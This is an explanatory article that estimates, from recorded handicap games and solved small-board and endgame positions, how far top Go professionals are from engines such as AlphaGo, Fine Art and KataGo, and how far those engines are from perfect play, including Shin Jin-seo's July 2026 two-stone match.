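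AlphaGo Master then played Ke at a slower pace in Wuzhen in May 2017 and won 3–0. Ke lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, and resigned the third after 209 moves, as the American Go E-Journal (2017) reported. AlphaGo readily gave up points once it calculated that it would win, so the half-point margin does not show that the first game was close.

Sixty straight wins set only a lower limit on the gap. A player with a 95% chance of winning each game has about a 5% chance of winning 60 in a row, so the streak cannot firmly rule out an engine that would lose one game in twenty. It also cannot distinguish an engine that loses one game in a thousand from one that never loses. Judging by the games, Wu thought in the thread *AlphaGo vs. AlphaGo* that Master's Elo rating was at least 3,800, and probably a couple of hundred points higher, when Ke's was around 3,600.

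DeepMind later published much higher ratings. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, and ran a tournament between AlphaGo versions at five seconds a move. AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten Fan Hui in 2015, was rated 3,144, AlphaGo Lee, the version that played in Seoul, 3,739, Master 4,858 and Zero 5,185. The top ratings come from games between programs and may not be on the same scale as Ke's 3,600, so subtracting his rating from Master's would not reliably measure the gap.

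The ratings accurately predicted results between the programs themselves. Zero's 327-point lead over Master predicts a score of about 87%, and Zero won 89 of 100 slow games in a separate match.

### Three stones between two programs

The day after Ke's first loss in Wuzhen, David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, told an audience there that AlphaGo Fan could give four stones to the best earlier programs, such as Zen and Crazy Stone, which had reached amateur 6-dan level. He said AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan three stones, and Master could give AlphaGo Lee three while using a tenth of the computation. Andy Okun reported these figures for the American Go Association.

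A participant in the thread with ez4u reported that Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's developers, had confirmed that Master and AlphaGo Lee played real handicap games with three stones on the board, and that DeepMind had not simply converted a winning percentage into stones. Earlier, in June 2016, wineandgolover had passed on a Chinese newspaper's claim, in *Is AlphaGo already four stones stronger?*, that the newest version could already give AlphaGo Lee four stones. Another user then found a slide from a Google talk that described the improvement as "definitely not four stones".

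Silver warned that Master's three-stone advantage over AlphaGo Lee might not convert directly to handicaps for humans. AlphaGo Lee's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol therefore doesn't show that Master could have given him at least three stones.

Adding up Silver's figures shows how far the conversion could go wrong. Before AlphaGo, programs had beaten 9-dan professionals when taking four or five stones, which puts them at most 3.5 to 4.5 full stones behind. Silver's three handicaps of four, three and three stones are worth 3.5, 2.5 and 2.5 full stones, a total of 8.5. Master would then be at least 4 to 5 full stones ahead of a 9 dan, and a game between them would be even at a handicap of about five stones. No engine has come close to that against top professionals in any recorded game.

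Another reason for doubt is that Silver gave three stones both for the gap between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee, which was 595 Elo points, and for the gap between AlphaGo Lee and Master, which was 1,119. By the Elo formula, AlphaGo Fan should win about one game in 32 against AlphaGo Lee, and AlphaGo Lee should win about one in 630 against Master. Some of the difference may come from rounding to whole stones, and a stone may also decide more games between stronger players.

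Professionals in Wuzhen suggested that the three-stone handicap might not carry over to human professionals, because AlphaGo plays slackly when ahead. A version of AlphaGo that received three stones might give its opponent plenty of chances to catch up, while a human professional would protect the lead.

In *AlphaGo Retiring Only From The Public, Not From Research*, a thread Bonobo opened, zermelo offered a second explanation. A new version trained on its predecessors' games may learn which life-and-death positions an older version misreads and steer the game towards them, but people may not misread those positions.

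Tests with KataGo support the professionals' explanation. In March 2020, in the forum thread *KataGo*, Vargo used KataGo with 35 playouts a move as a stand-in for a human professional, because it won about 48% of its games against an early version of Leela Zero that he took to be of professional level. He then had KataGo with 1,600 visits give the stand-in three stones, with a komi of 0.5. The stronger KataGo, playing White, won 24 games and lost 11.

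Wu replied that such tests probably overestimated the handicap a professional would need, because KataGo did not yet have the change that makes it protect a lead. Vargo repeated the test with the new version playing Black, keeping the same network and 35 playouts, and White won 7 games and lost 28. With a five-stone handicap and 8,000 visits for White, White had won 6–4 against the old version but lost 10–0 to the new one.

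White's win rate in the three-stone games fell from 69% to 20% only because Black had become more careful, with no change in its general strength. When Vargo gave White 8,000 visits at three stones, Black won 6–4, so three stones was roughly a fair handicap for the stand-in. Ten games is a small sample, though, and Wu thought even the new version might not protect a lead as well as a professional does.

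### Fine Art on the Fox server

Tencent's engine Fine Art played the first large set of handicap games against people. At first it played professionals without a handicap. *Ke Jie vs Fine Art* (Amtiskaw, 2017) collects 21 games the two had played on Fox by March 2017. Ke won most of the early games and lost most of the later ones. The engine was evidently improving quickly, so a result against "Fine Art" means little without a date.

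After an upgrade on 10 January 2018, Fine Art gave professionals two stones. The International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones* reports that the engine won 30 of 34 such games. Ke lost his game on 17 January in only 77 moves. He conceded that Fine Art was his equal even when it gave him two stones.

Thirty wins in 34 games is 88%, but with so few games the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 95%. That range fits what Nate Morse recently told Lantz, that Fine Art wins about 90% of its two-stone games on Fox, played at a minute a move. It wins somewhat more often against an average professional and a little less often against the very best. Morse added that when a professional does win, the margin is usually half a point or a point and a half, and only exceptionally three and a half, so even then Black has lost nearly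 all of the head start.

If White wins nine games in ten at two stones, the fair handicap is more than two stones. So, at least in fast games, Fine Art's lead over professionals was larger than the lowest of the old estimates of God's lead over them.

It is hard to tell how much larger the fair handicap would be, partly because komi can change how much a two-stone handicap is worth. If White also receives the 7.5 points of an even game, Black's head start falls from about 21 points to 13.5, or about one full stone. Morse's figure for the Fox games is 18 or 19 points, which implies little or no komi, but the komi may have been different in Ke's game two years after AlphaGo's first match.

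Fine Art's way of resigning may also have affected the count. Engines usually resign when their win rate falls below 5 or 10%. At two stones with full komi, Facebook's ELF gave White a 0.4% chance of winning before the first move, so a similar unmodified engine would resign at once. Uberdude (2018), in *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT*, guessed from Fine Art's behaviour that it played to about move 100 and resigned if it had not reduced its deficit by then. A professional who was still well ahead at that point would win without having to protect the lead through the second half of the game. The small margins Morse describes show that at least some games went to the end.

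### Slower games at two stones

Uberdude's thread was about a game in which a professional had more time and more at stake. Li Qincheng, a Chinese 9 dan, beat Ke Jie in the final of a Tencent tournament on 20 November 2018. The next day he played Fine Art with two stones and won convincingly in a long, untidy fight.

Uberdude thought Li had steered the game well. Early on, Fine Art got into a fight in which Li had the clear but difficult task of keeping his own stones alive and White's from escaping. A strong human can read out a fight like that. Fine Art had little chance to catch up the way engines usually do, by judging quieter positions better than their opponents.

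Another participant said the time limit was two hours each and noted that Li apparently still gave the full 7.5 points of komi. If so, Li beat the engine with a head start of only 13.5 points, which is more impressive than winning with an ordinary two-stone handicap.

Lee Sedol's last professional games were the other slow test. He had announced his retirement in November 2019, saying he did not think he could beat AI programs. His opponent was HanDol, an engine from the Korean company NHN that had beaten five of the country's best players in January of that year, according to The Korea Times (2021). Its reputation rested partly on a claimed Elo rating above AlphaGo Master's. Kirby (2019), in *Lee Sedol v HanDol*, found no explanation of how that rating was measured and gave it little weight.

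The organisers adjusted the handicap after each result. Lee took two stones on 18 December and won after 92 moves. CGTN's *Go master Lee Se-dol beats AI player HanDol* (2019) attributed the win to an early mistake by the engine. A participant in Kirby's thread noted that HanDol had run some two million playouts on Lee's move 78, so a lack of computing power is unlikely to explain the loss. HanDol won the second game, which was even. For the third, on 21 December, Lee had two stones again and lost after 181 moves, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol drops to AI player in final career match* (2020).

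Lee was not impressed by HanDol's handicap play. In an interview that Kirby summarised, he admitted that it had found some moves he had not thought of, but said that younger professionals could probably have won the third game. This is plausible, because Lee was 36 and retiring, and engines of that time had little or no training in playing from behind. He may also have been consoling himself for the loss.

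The professionals won two of the three slow games at two stones. If an engine won 88% of two-stone games, as Fine Art did in January 2018, professionals would win at least two of three only about 4% of the time. The difference could be luck, or HanDol may have been weaker than Fine Art. Professionals may also play much better at a handicap when they have hours to think.

### Practice games with KataGo

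Since KataGo is free, professionals can play it at home at any handicap, and most of these games never become public. Yoonyoung, a Korean professional, published eight videos of her games against KataGo. She took three stones in most games and received points instead in one or two, and she lost every time. She did not want to move up to four stones. Choi Cheolhan, a former world-class player from Korea, published a win at two stones.

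These games show that both results were possible, but neither player found the handicap at which they would win half their games. Professionals are often reluctant to take more stones even when they keep losing, so there are few games at three stones and even fewer at four.

Korean newspapers described this private practice in July 2026, when Shin played his match. The Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that KataGo had dominated professionals at two stones and won a good number of games at three or four. Seoul Shinmun (2026) reported sweeping engine victories in countless practice games at two stones, and said that some professionals had lost even with four.

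Neither paper names the players or gives KataGo's settings, and the claim of sweeping victories leaves out Choi's win. Both articles celebrated Shin's first win over KataGo, so the papers had a reason to exaggerate its strength. A loss at four stones is also weak evidence about the fair handicap, because professionals who won 90% of a few hundred games at four stones would still lose dozens.

### Weighing the games

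The table lists the games in order. A dash marks a condition that is not established.

| Date | Engine | Player | Stones and komi | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol | Even, 7.5 | 2 hours each | Engine 4–1 |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Professionals online | Even | Mostly 20–30 second periods | Engine 60–0 |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie | Even | — | Engine 3–0 |
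| January 2018 | Fine Art | Professionals on Fox | 2 stones, komi — | — | Engine 30–4 |
| 17 January 2018 | Fine Art | Ke Jie | 2 stones, komi — | — | Engine, 77 moves |
| 21 November 2018 | Fine Art | Li Qincheng | 2 stones, reportedly 7.5 | 2 hours each | Li |
| 18 December 2019 | HanDol | Lee Sedol | 2 stones, komi — | — | Lee, 92 moves |
| 19 December 2019 | HanDol | Lee Sedol | Even | — | Engine |
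| 21 December 2019 | HanDol | Lee Sedol | 2 stones, komi — | — | Engine, 181 moves |
| Undated practice | KataGo | Yoonyoung | Mostly 3 stones | — | Engine won all |
| Undated practice | KataGo | Choi Cheolhan | 2 stones | — | Choi |
| Fox games, Morse's estimate | Fine Art | Professionals | 2 stones, little or no komi | 1 minute a move | Engine about 90% |
| Practice before July 2026 | KataGo | Unnamed professionals | 3 or 4 stones | — | Some engine wins |

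The large samples come from fast games, which favour the engine. A professional with a minute a move has to judge a complicated position largely by intuition, while an engine can examine thousands of continuations in that time. Protecting a lead also takes time, because Black has to check every quiet-looking move for a threat.

The 90% probably overstates how often Fine Art would beat the same people in a serious match, partly because professionals may try less hard when little is at stake, while an engine plays no worse. Morse described the earlier games to Lantz as casual, with no serious money at stake. Li's exhibition game and Lee's farewell came closest to being exceptions. Fine Art also became the Chinese national team's official training program in 2018 (Sixth Tone, 2018), and a professional who is training may try an unfamiliar opening to see how the engine answers it.

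Games become public when someone finds them worth sharing. Ke's quick loss made news because he was the world's best-known player, and Choi's win circulated because such wins were rare. Fine Art's count of 34 games is more useful because it includes both wins and losses, but it covers only the week or so after an upgrade, when professionals were still getting used to the new version.

Fine Art in 2018 and HanDol in 2019 were probably weaker than the best engines of 2026 and worse at playing from behind, so professionals may have won games that they would have lost to the 2026 engines. But professionals who had practised against engines for years knew better what to expect by 2026, which could have helped them in the later games.

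For a leading professional in a slow, serious game, this record supports a fair handicap of between two and three stones, or about 21 to 35 points. The fast games rule out a handicap much below two stones, unless they used full komi, and the slow games make more than three unlikely. Vargo's test found three stones about right for an artificial professional, which also fits the upper end of the range, given Wu's warning that such tests overestimate the handicap. An ordinary professional playing at a minute per move may well have needed three stones, and perhaps four against a well-tuned engine on strong hardware.

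## What happened when Shin Jin-seo took two stones from KataGo in July 2026?

Unlike most of the earlier handicap games, Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo was slow, had published terms and carried substantial prize money. Shin played three games in a television studio in Seoul, on 17, 19 and 21 July, and took two stones in each. He lost the first by resignation, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

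The match marked the tenth anniversary of Lee Sedol's games against AlphaGo. The match's Korean name, Gisin, means "god of Go", the imaginary opponent the professionals used in their old estimates. Nate Morse told Lantz that the sponsors were wealthy Korean businessmen who follow top-level Go.

### Terms and forecasts

White received half a point of komi, and newspapers put Shin's head start at 18 or 18.5 points. KataGo estimated his win rate at 99% before the first move.

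The Kyunghyang Shinmun lists the other terms. Shin had five hours for each game, then 30 seconds for each remaining move, with no second chance if he overran. KataGo had up to 20 seconds a move. The Go server Tygem ran it on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, and Lee Dan-bi, a 1-dan professional, placed its stones on the board. The Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (2026) adds that KataGo had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking.

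Shin received 50 million won for each game and another 50 million for each win. Winning two games also earned him a luxury car. He collected 250 million won in total, or about $168,000.

Shin said he chose two stones because humans could not beat AI in an even game, but three stones would give him the advantage, according to Son Min-ho, who covered the match for the Korea JoongAng Daily. Shin planned to avoid fighting and protect his 18 points to the end.

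Most forecasts were less optimistic. Many people in Korean Go said that even one win would be a success, and Seoul Shinmun wrote that top professionals found KataGo hard to beat even with three stones. The Korea Times cited analysts who thought six might be necessary. Six stones would be a head start of 77 points, and no recorded game between an engine and a top professional supports a handicap close to that large.

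In an interview a week after the match, Shin said that he had never beaten KataGo with two stones while preparing, although the version he practised against was weaker and had less time per move than the one in the match (Seoul Shinmun, *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다*, 2026). If he was also right that three stones would make him the favourite, his fair handicap was between 21 and 35 points, the same range that the earlier games suggest.

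### Game 1: an unfamiliar third move

White moves first in a handicap game, so the third move was KataGo's second. Black already had a stone in the upper-right corner. White would normally either extend along the right side or approach that stone, which means playing close enough to stop Black from enclosing the corner. KataGo approached from three spaces away, a distance professionals hardly ever choose because it puts so little pressure on the corner.

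Shin thought the move might have lost White about a point. If so, KataGo was now 19.5 points behind instead of 18.5, a small loss for getting a human opponent into a position he had not prepared for. Shin told reporters that this move had made a month of work useless and that he never got to play the game he wanted.

Morse told Lantz that Shin took the surprising move as a sign that KataGo would choose moves designed to exploit him, so he began too defensively. When KataGo then forced him to be more active, Morse said, Shin felt he had to make up for his passive start and entered a fight in the centre. Shin told Seoul Shinmun that his state of mind was also to blame. He believed that a human who fell behind an engine could never catch up, and the thought unsettled him even while he was ahead.

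The game began to turn against Shin at about move 70, according to the Kyunghyang Shinmun. The players fought fiercely along the lower side, and around move 103 Shin tried to separate White's stones there from those in the centre. At that point the win rate favoured White for the first time. KataGo then played on the second line inside Black's lower-right corner and captured five stones. Shin started a ko at the top as a last attempt, but fell further behind and resigned after 245 moves. The engine estimated that he was 28.8 points behind.

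Shin still had an hour and 51 minutes left, so he did not lose for lack of time. He had spent about three hours and nine minutes on 122 moves, or a minute and a half each, more than four times KataGo's limit. Extra time helped him less than it might have because he doubted his own reading. The Yangcheng Evening News points out that when an engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its opponent is almost certain that it has an answer ready. A human who bluffed the same way would meet more resistance.

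### Game 2: fifty moves from memory

Early in the second game, the players followed one of the longest joseki in Go, a variation of the flying knife that ran for more than 50 moves in the lower-right corner. Engines made the flying knife popular. The Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Shin made no errors in the sequence and that it settled a quarter of the board.

Neither side gains much on the other in such a sequence, which suits the player who is already ahead. Afterward, Shin still had most of his 18.5-point lead, and White had only three quarters of the board left to win it back. Shin had also played about 25 of his moves from memory. In an unfamiliar position, he might have lost a fraction of a point on each.

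The Chinese and Korean reports differ on who chose the joseki. The Yangcheng Evening News describes it as Shin's plan to leave less of the board to play for, while the JoongAng article says KataGo started it. Both can be true, since either player could have left the sequence early. Morse explains that KataGo played along because it doesn't account for what an opponent has memorised. Professionals still make mistakes in this joseki against each other, but Shin had learned the correct moves from KataGo itself.

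According to Asia Today's *신진서, 현존 최강 AI ‘카타고’에 승리…“절단 수가 승착”*, the engine's estimate of Shin's win rate stayed at 99% until after move 150, but his estimated lead had shrunk to about 6 points by move 160. KataGo had therefore taken back about 12 of the 18.5 points while Shin's win rate barely changed.

Shin then cut White's large central group in two. (Asia Today and the Kyunghyang Shinmun place the cut at move 160, and the JoongAng article places it at move 102.) The cut raised his lead from 6 points to 8, but his win rate fell to 98%, and later in the fight to 89%. The win rate can fall as the lead grows because an 8-point lead with large groups in danger is less secure than a 6-point lead on a quiet board. One misread move in such a fight can lose 20 points, while a misjudged endgame move usually loses one or two.

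Shin had promised to avoid this kind of fight. Afterwards he said that he had held back many times, and that he made the cut because he had enough time to read it out. He had no win rate to consult, and told Seoul Shinmun that he could only guess how far ahead he was and would have played more safely had he known. During the middle game he thought for a while that he was losing. Still, he called the cut the winning move. By the engine's estimate, it gained two points at some risk, so he judged the fight well even though he misjudged the score.

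Shin won by 4.5 points. The game lasted about four hours and 50 minutes and took 290 moves by the Korean count, or 299 by the Chinese count.

### Game 3: paying for a quiet board

KataGo opened the last game differently, with a stone on a 3-4 point in the upper-left corner. Each corner has two 3-4 points, which are three lines from one edge and four from the other. In training, Shin had usually answered on a particular 3-4 point in the lower right, which led to similar games and gave him a high win rate. This time he thought for two minutes and 25 seconds and chose the other 3-4 point in that corner. He says in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다* that he wanted to try a new path, which KataGo probably knew and he did not.

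This was the opposite of his approach in the second game, when playing from memory had kept him safe. It worked because the opening led to a quiet position. Shin was happy with the result because he had enough territory and solid stones that White could not easily attack. Around move 80 he built a large framework from the top side into the centre, and later turned it into territory.

In a fight in the upper right, Shin accepted a small loss to keep the position simple. According to Segye Ilbo, the commentator Park Jung-sang, a 9-dan professional, told viewers that Shin had taken the loss on purpose. Park considered this the most impressive part of a perfect game.

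A player who is ahead should sometimes give up points for safety. Suppose Black leads by 15 points. A complicated move keeps the whole lead nine times in ten, but one time in ten Black misreads something and ends up 5 points behind, so the average result is a 13-point lead. A simple move guarantees a 12-point lead. It gives up one point on average but removes the 10% risk of falling behind. An engine whose evaluation assumes engine-like play from Black would rate the complicated move as safe and the simple one as a three-point loss.

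Shin can make such a trade only if he knows roughly how many points it loses and how much lead he has left. He counted the board several times, and there was little serious fighting before the end. The game lasted 221 moves and about three hours and 20 minutes. His win rate never fell below 95% according to The Korea Times, or below 99% according to the Korean newspapers.

Comparing the plan with the styles of two earlier Korean champions, Shin thought the steady play of Lee Chang-ho, who made few mistakes, would do better in a calm game than Lee Sedol's fighting style. Shin naturally prefers to fight, and he found it very hard to give up his style and play only for the win.

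When Shin fought back in practice, KataGo sometimes overturned the game early, and even when he got through a fight with a reasonable compromise, it later made up a good deal of ground. He therefore decided to defend, and to use the fact that KataGo plays only "blue spots", the moves that analysis programs mark in blue as an engine's top choice. Shin said after the match that KataGo's weakness was being too perfect, because even when behind it would not try a risky move that lowered its win rate.

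### Subtracting the final margins

It is tempting to measure KataGo's advantage by subtracting Shin's winning margin from his head start.

| Game | Date | Moves | Result for Shin | Head start minus final margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | 245 | Lost by resignation | No final score |
| 2 | 19 July | 290 or 299 | Won by 4.5 | 14 |
| 3 | 21 July | 221 | Won by 11.5 | 7 |

By this calculation, KataGo was 14 points better in the second game and 7 points better in the third. Seven points is only the value of moving first. Morse told Lantz that this implied Shin could have kept the third game close by taking Black without komi, but he called the idea absurd and said he did not really believe it.

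If we treat the engine's last estimate in the first game as a score, the same calculation gives 18.5 + 28.8, or about 47 points. The three figures would then be 47, 14 and 7, with an average of almost 23. An advantage of 23 points would make KataGo the favourite against a player who starts 18.5 points ahead, yet it lost two of the three games. The first figure is inflated because a losing player takes risks and falls further behind when they fail, so a resigned game does not belong in an average of margins.

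The subtraction has a similar problem in the two completed games, because it counts as part of KataGo's advantage some points that Shin deliberately gave up to simplify the position. Morse thought Shin lost most of the seven points in the third game this way. He saw no move by Shin that he would call a mistake, only a gradual loss that Shin largely controlled. Seven points over about 110 moves is 0.06 points a move, net of any points that KataGo lost.

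KataGo's attempts to come back have the opposite effect on the margin. When a gamble fails, KataGo loses by more than it had to, and the subtraction makes it look weaker than it was. Shin's remarks about its play suggest that KataGo took few such risks, so this effect was probably small.

More important for the comparison with an even game, Shin could play this cautiously only because he was ahead. A player without a lead has no spare points to give up for a simpler game. Shin said that he would find it hard to beat an engine in an even game by defending, and would have to return to his fighting style to make the game unpredictable. In the one game where he was drawn into that kind of play early, he lost his entire head start. An advantage of 7 points over a cautious Black is therefore compatible with a much larger one in an even game.

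### Two wins in three games

Won and lost games avoid the problem with margins, but three of them say very little. If Shin has a fixed chance p of winning each game, his chance of winning at least two of three is

3p² − 2p³

If Shin's chance of winning each game were p = 10%, his chance of winning at least two of three would be 0.030 − 0.002 = 0.028, or 2.8%. Professionals win roughly 10% of fast two-stone games against Fine Art, so Shin's result would have been quite surprising if his chances had been the same. At p = 50%, he would win at least two of three half the time.

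A 95% confidence interval for p, Shin's chance of winning a two-stone game, excludes any value that would make a result at least this good, or at least this bad, happen less than 2.5% of the time. For two wins in three games, the exact interval runs from about 9% to 99%, so the match alone is compatible with Shin being a heavy underdog at two stones or an overwhelming favourite.

The range is very wide when converted to stones. Nobody has measured how much each extra point raises a professional's chance against an engine, so suppose, for illustration, that 14 points raise it from 50% to 90% and that the chance follows a logistic curve. If Shin's true chance was 9%, he needed about 14 more points for an even match, which makes his fair handicap about three stones. If it was 99%, he had about 30 points more than he needed and could have given KataGo points instead of taking stones. Earlier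 games rule out the second possibility, but these three games alone do not.

Comparing two specific win rates, 10% and 50%, is more useful. The chance of exactly two wins in three games is 3p²(1 − p), which is 2.7% if Shin wins 10% of games and 37.5% if he wins half, so the result is about 14 times as likely at the higher rate. Three games are too few to measure his win rate precisely, but they can change a forecast a great deal. Someone who thought before the match that 10% was three times as plausible as 50% should now consider 50% between four and five times as plausible as 10%.

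The calculation assumes that Shin's chance of winning was the same in all three games. This is unlikely, because he learned from the first game how KataGo might open and what happened when he abandoned his plan. But excluding that loss after seeing the results would bias the estimate. It would leave only the two wins that followed, and a player with a 10% chance of winning each game would win two in a row only 1% of the time. In another match, KataGo might play something unexpected in every game.

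Professionals had also won two of the three slow games at two stones against Fine Art and HanDol in 2018 and 2019. Including Shin's match, they won four of six, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 22% to 96% for their win rate. The pooled figure is rough because the games involved three players and three engines, and Li Qincheng apparently gave full komi in his game. Still, four wins in six would be unlikely if leading professionals won only one slow game in ten at two stones.

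### Was KataGo held back?

KataGo played on consumer graphics cards with a limit of 20 seconds a move, so a much stronger setup was possible. Shin did not think this seriously weakened KataGo, because he believed 20 seconds was enough for it to find its best move every time without errors. According to the JoongAng article, KataGo reportedly examined 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If these are visits, it was searching over 50 times as much as the 500 visits in its sample settings, and more than three times as much as the strongest version in Vargo's tests.

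The ban on thinking during Shin's turns probably weakened KataGo more. If Shin averaged a minute and a half per move, as in the first game, KataGo could have had over five times as much computing time. Much of it would have gone into replies that Shin did not play, so the benefit would have been smaller. Morse mentions that people who ran KataGo at home with much more search found some different moves for White during the big fight in game 2. KataGo was already losing by then, and those moves might not have changed the result.

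Morse thinks KataGo's handicap setting mattered more. This setting, the playout doubling advantage, makes KataGo play as if it could search more than its opponent. Morse talked a good deal with David Wu during the match and believes the setting was off or turned down, which would explain why KataGo did not press harder in the third game. He also thinks that with the setting on, KataGo would have made the fight in the second game more difficult and could have won.

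The third move of game 1 does not fit this explanation. When Morse saw it, he took it as a sign that the handicap setting was on, because such a move makes the game strange for a weaker opponent. He said KataGo is extremely unlikely to choose it with the setting off, although its search has a small random element. He could only conclude that something very unusual had happened. The settings may have changed between the first game and the others. The terms the newspapers published were the same for every game, but they cover the hardware and time limits and leave out the handicap setting.

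Even at full strength, the default version of this setting is mild. At two stones, KataGo plays as if it had at most about twice its opponent's search. It is doubtful that this would have turned an 11.5-point loss into a win, but a higher value tuned for Shin might have made a larger difference.

Shin's practice games are the first reason to credit him for the result. He had lost every two-stone game to a weaker and faster KataGo, so the engine's limited time cannot by itself explain why he beat a stronger one twice, unless the handicap setting was on in practice and off in the match. Shin did not say whether he practiced with it on. If the settings did not differ in this way, he must have played better in the match than in training, or been lucky. He may well have played better, since he had five hours on the clock and a large prize at stake.

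Shin's third win, by 11.5 points, was also unusually large. Professionals rarely beat Fine Art at the same handicap, and when they do, the margin is usually tiny. Morse doubted that anyone had ever beaten it by 11.5. He thought Shin read out sequences better than KataGo in all three games, but KataGo was far better at judging the resulting positions. Shin might see two lines that both left him ahead and be unable to tell whether he would win by nine points or by seven. With a large lead, either choice was good enough, so the two-stone handicap protected him where he was weaker.

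Both explanations are probably partly right. KataGo could have been more dangerous if it had been thinking during Shin's turns and had used a tuned handicap setting, and Shin played better than most people in Go had expected. Morse considers him the strongest player in history by a clear margin. The match therefore suggests that a fair handicap for Shin against this version of KataGo in slow games is about two stones. A typical 9 dan would probably need more.

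### Shin's caution and the plan for a rematch

After the third game, Shin said he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones, and he was reluctant to discuss a different handicap for a future match. He did not think his result compared with Lee Sedol's win over AlphaGo, which came in an even game. A week later he told Seoul Shinmun that no human could beat an engine without a handicap, even if all of humanity made it a goal.

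Park said that if humans had not studied with AI for the past ten years, even a three-stone game would have been difficult. That would mean studying with AI has been worth up to a full stone, but this is a commentator's impression from the day of the victory, and no games have tested it.

Morse heard at the US Go Congress that the sponsors want an annual match between KataGo and the top-ranked player, who in 2027 will probably be Shin again. The next match may keep the two-stone handicap but let KataGo compute during its opponent's turns and switch on its handicap setting. If Shin wins that too, the sponsors might try a smaller handicap, perhaps Black without komi, and return KataGo to its 2026 settings. Morse's account is second-hand, and no rematch had taken place by autumn 2026.

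## How far are the best engines themselves from perfect play?

Shin's results show roughly how far the best human is from KataGo. We can only estimate KataGo's distance from perfect play indirectly, because nobody has solved Go on the full board. The evidence comes from smaller boards, endgames with known solutions, games between copies of one engine, and the judgement of people who have studied those games.

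### Small boards

Solving a board means proving that Black can force a certain score against every defence and that White can prevent Black from doing better. Boards have been solved exactly only up to about 5 by 6 points, and even the 6-by-6 board has no rigorous solution, as Wu said in an interview on Go Magic.

For 7 by 7 there is instead an opening book, a large tree of positions with KataGo's evaluation of each. Wu used at least a couple of months of computing time to build it and a similar book for 8 by 8. KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) compares the results with several decades of human analysis. With area scoring, the book has Black winning by 9 points, the same result as in earlier analysis. Under Japanese rules it has Black winning by only 8, although the consensus had long been 9.

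White gains the point by making a solid connection in the opening that most earlier analysts had rejected. The connection works because of a cut at move 12, a single stone that Black can capture. If Black does capture it, White can play a move nearby that would otherwise fail, because White now threatens to squeeze Black's stones. If Black resists, a complicated fight follows, with capturing races and kos, and the result still seems to be 8 points. (In the Go Magic interview Wu credits the improvement to Black, but a fall from 9 to 8 is a gain for White.)

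A research program by Chou and colleagues nearly found this in 2011. Its search played the critical moves but went wrong later in the same lines. They also didn't publish which side made the last move, which usually accounts for the difference between a Japanese score and a Chinese one. Li Zhe led another attempt in 2015 and may not have known of their paper.

Human analysts with years to work were therefore probably off by one point, on a board with less than a seventh as many intersections as the full one. A player would do much worse during a game, and so would KataGo without the book. KataGo's live analysis misjudges one line that matters for the 8-point result, and only the deeper search behind the book corrected the mistake. Errors may remain in the less explored branches, and the developers invite readers to look for them.

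KataGo's ordinary networks were not good enough to build a 9-by-9 opening book. Wu found that the engine kept changing its preferred lines and refuting its own play. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, he trained a network for several months only on 9-by-9 positions, including large trees of positions that the main networks had significantly misjudged. The resulting book is still growing, and KataGo's site dates the latest version to February 2026. Wu said it was easy to reach side variations with a win rate of around 70%, which means those positions are unsolved, since a solved position is a certain win, loss or tie.

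Wu guesses that the best engines, with a specialised network and millions of playouts a move, make no real mistakes in many of their 9-by-9 games. The full board has more than four times as many intersections. KataGo played Shin on the full board with a general network and far less search, so it almost certainly made errors in those games. We cannot work out from small-board play how many points those errors lost.

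### Endgames with exact answers

Researchers can test KataGo against a perfect opponent late in the game. In *Analysing KATAGO*, Husna and Müller (2025) used 22 problems from Berlekamp and Wolfe's *Mathematical Go*. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point if both sides play perfectly.

Their exact solver, which Müller had developed earlier, first finds the stones and territory that are already safe. The rest of the board splits into small independent regions, and the solver calculates a combinatorial value for each. It then compares the moves by incentive, a measure of how much a move improves the position. If one move's incentive beats all the others, that move is best and the solver stops there. Otherwise it searches the remaining candidates. It can solve puzzles with solutions of more than 60 moves.

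Husna and Müller also made versions of the 22 problems with the same local values but clearer walls between the regions. Playing nine of these out perfectly gave 126 more positions, and simplified versions of a large problem, C.11, gave another 371. They then counted how often KataGo chose an optimal move, using a small network and a large one, with and without a search of 100 visits. The table gives averages over five runs.

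| Positions | Number | Small network alone | Large network alone | Small network, 100 visits | Large network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 40% | 58.2% | 43.6% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 35.5% | 61.8% | 40.9% | 77.3% |
| From perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 94.3% | 84% | 98.3% |
| Simplified C.11 | 371 | 95.8% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 99.7% |

The original problems are hard because most have only one or two winning moves. Many of the later positions have four to ten, and they get easier as the regions fill up.

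More search steadily helped the small network, but even with 102,400 visits it solved only about 60% of the original and modified problems. The large network improved at first and then got worse. In the modified C.11 problem, it chose a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one with more search. It rated both winning and losing moves very highly, so its choice between them was close to random. In C.3, it never identified the only winning move, and after 25,600 visits nearly all of its search went into a losing move.

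Husna and Müller attribute many of the mistakes to long corridors of similar value, where the network has not learned which corridor is worth slightly more and often chooses a simple capture instead. KataGo also seems to search for any winning move rather than the most valuable one. In the simplified C.11 positions where one incentive was better than all others, the large network with 100 visits found a winning move every time, but found the move with the best incentive only 73.8% of the time.

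In full games against the solver, the large network with 500 visits kept the win in 90.8% of games from the perfect-play positions and in every game from the simplified C.11 positions. The 90.8% is lower than the 98.3% in the table because one wrong move can lose a game. If KataGo had six difficult decisions in a game and got each right 98.3% of the time, it would keep the win in about 90% of games (0.983⁶).

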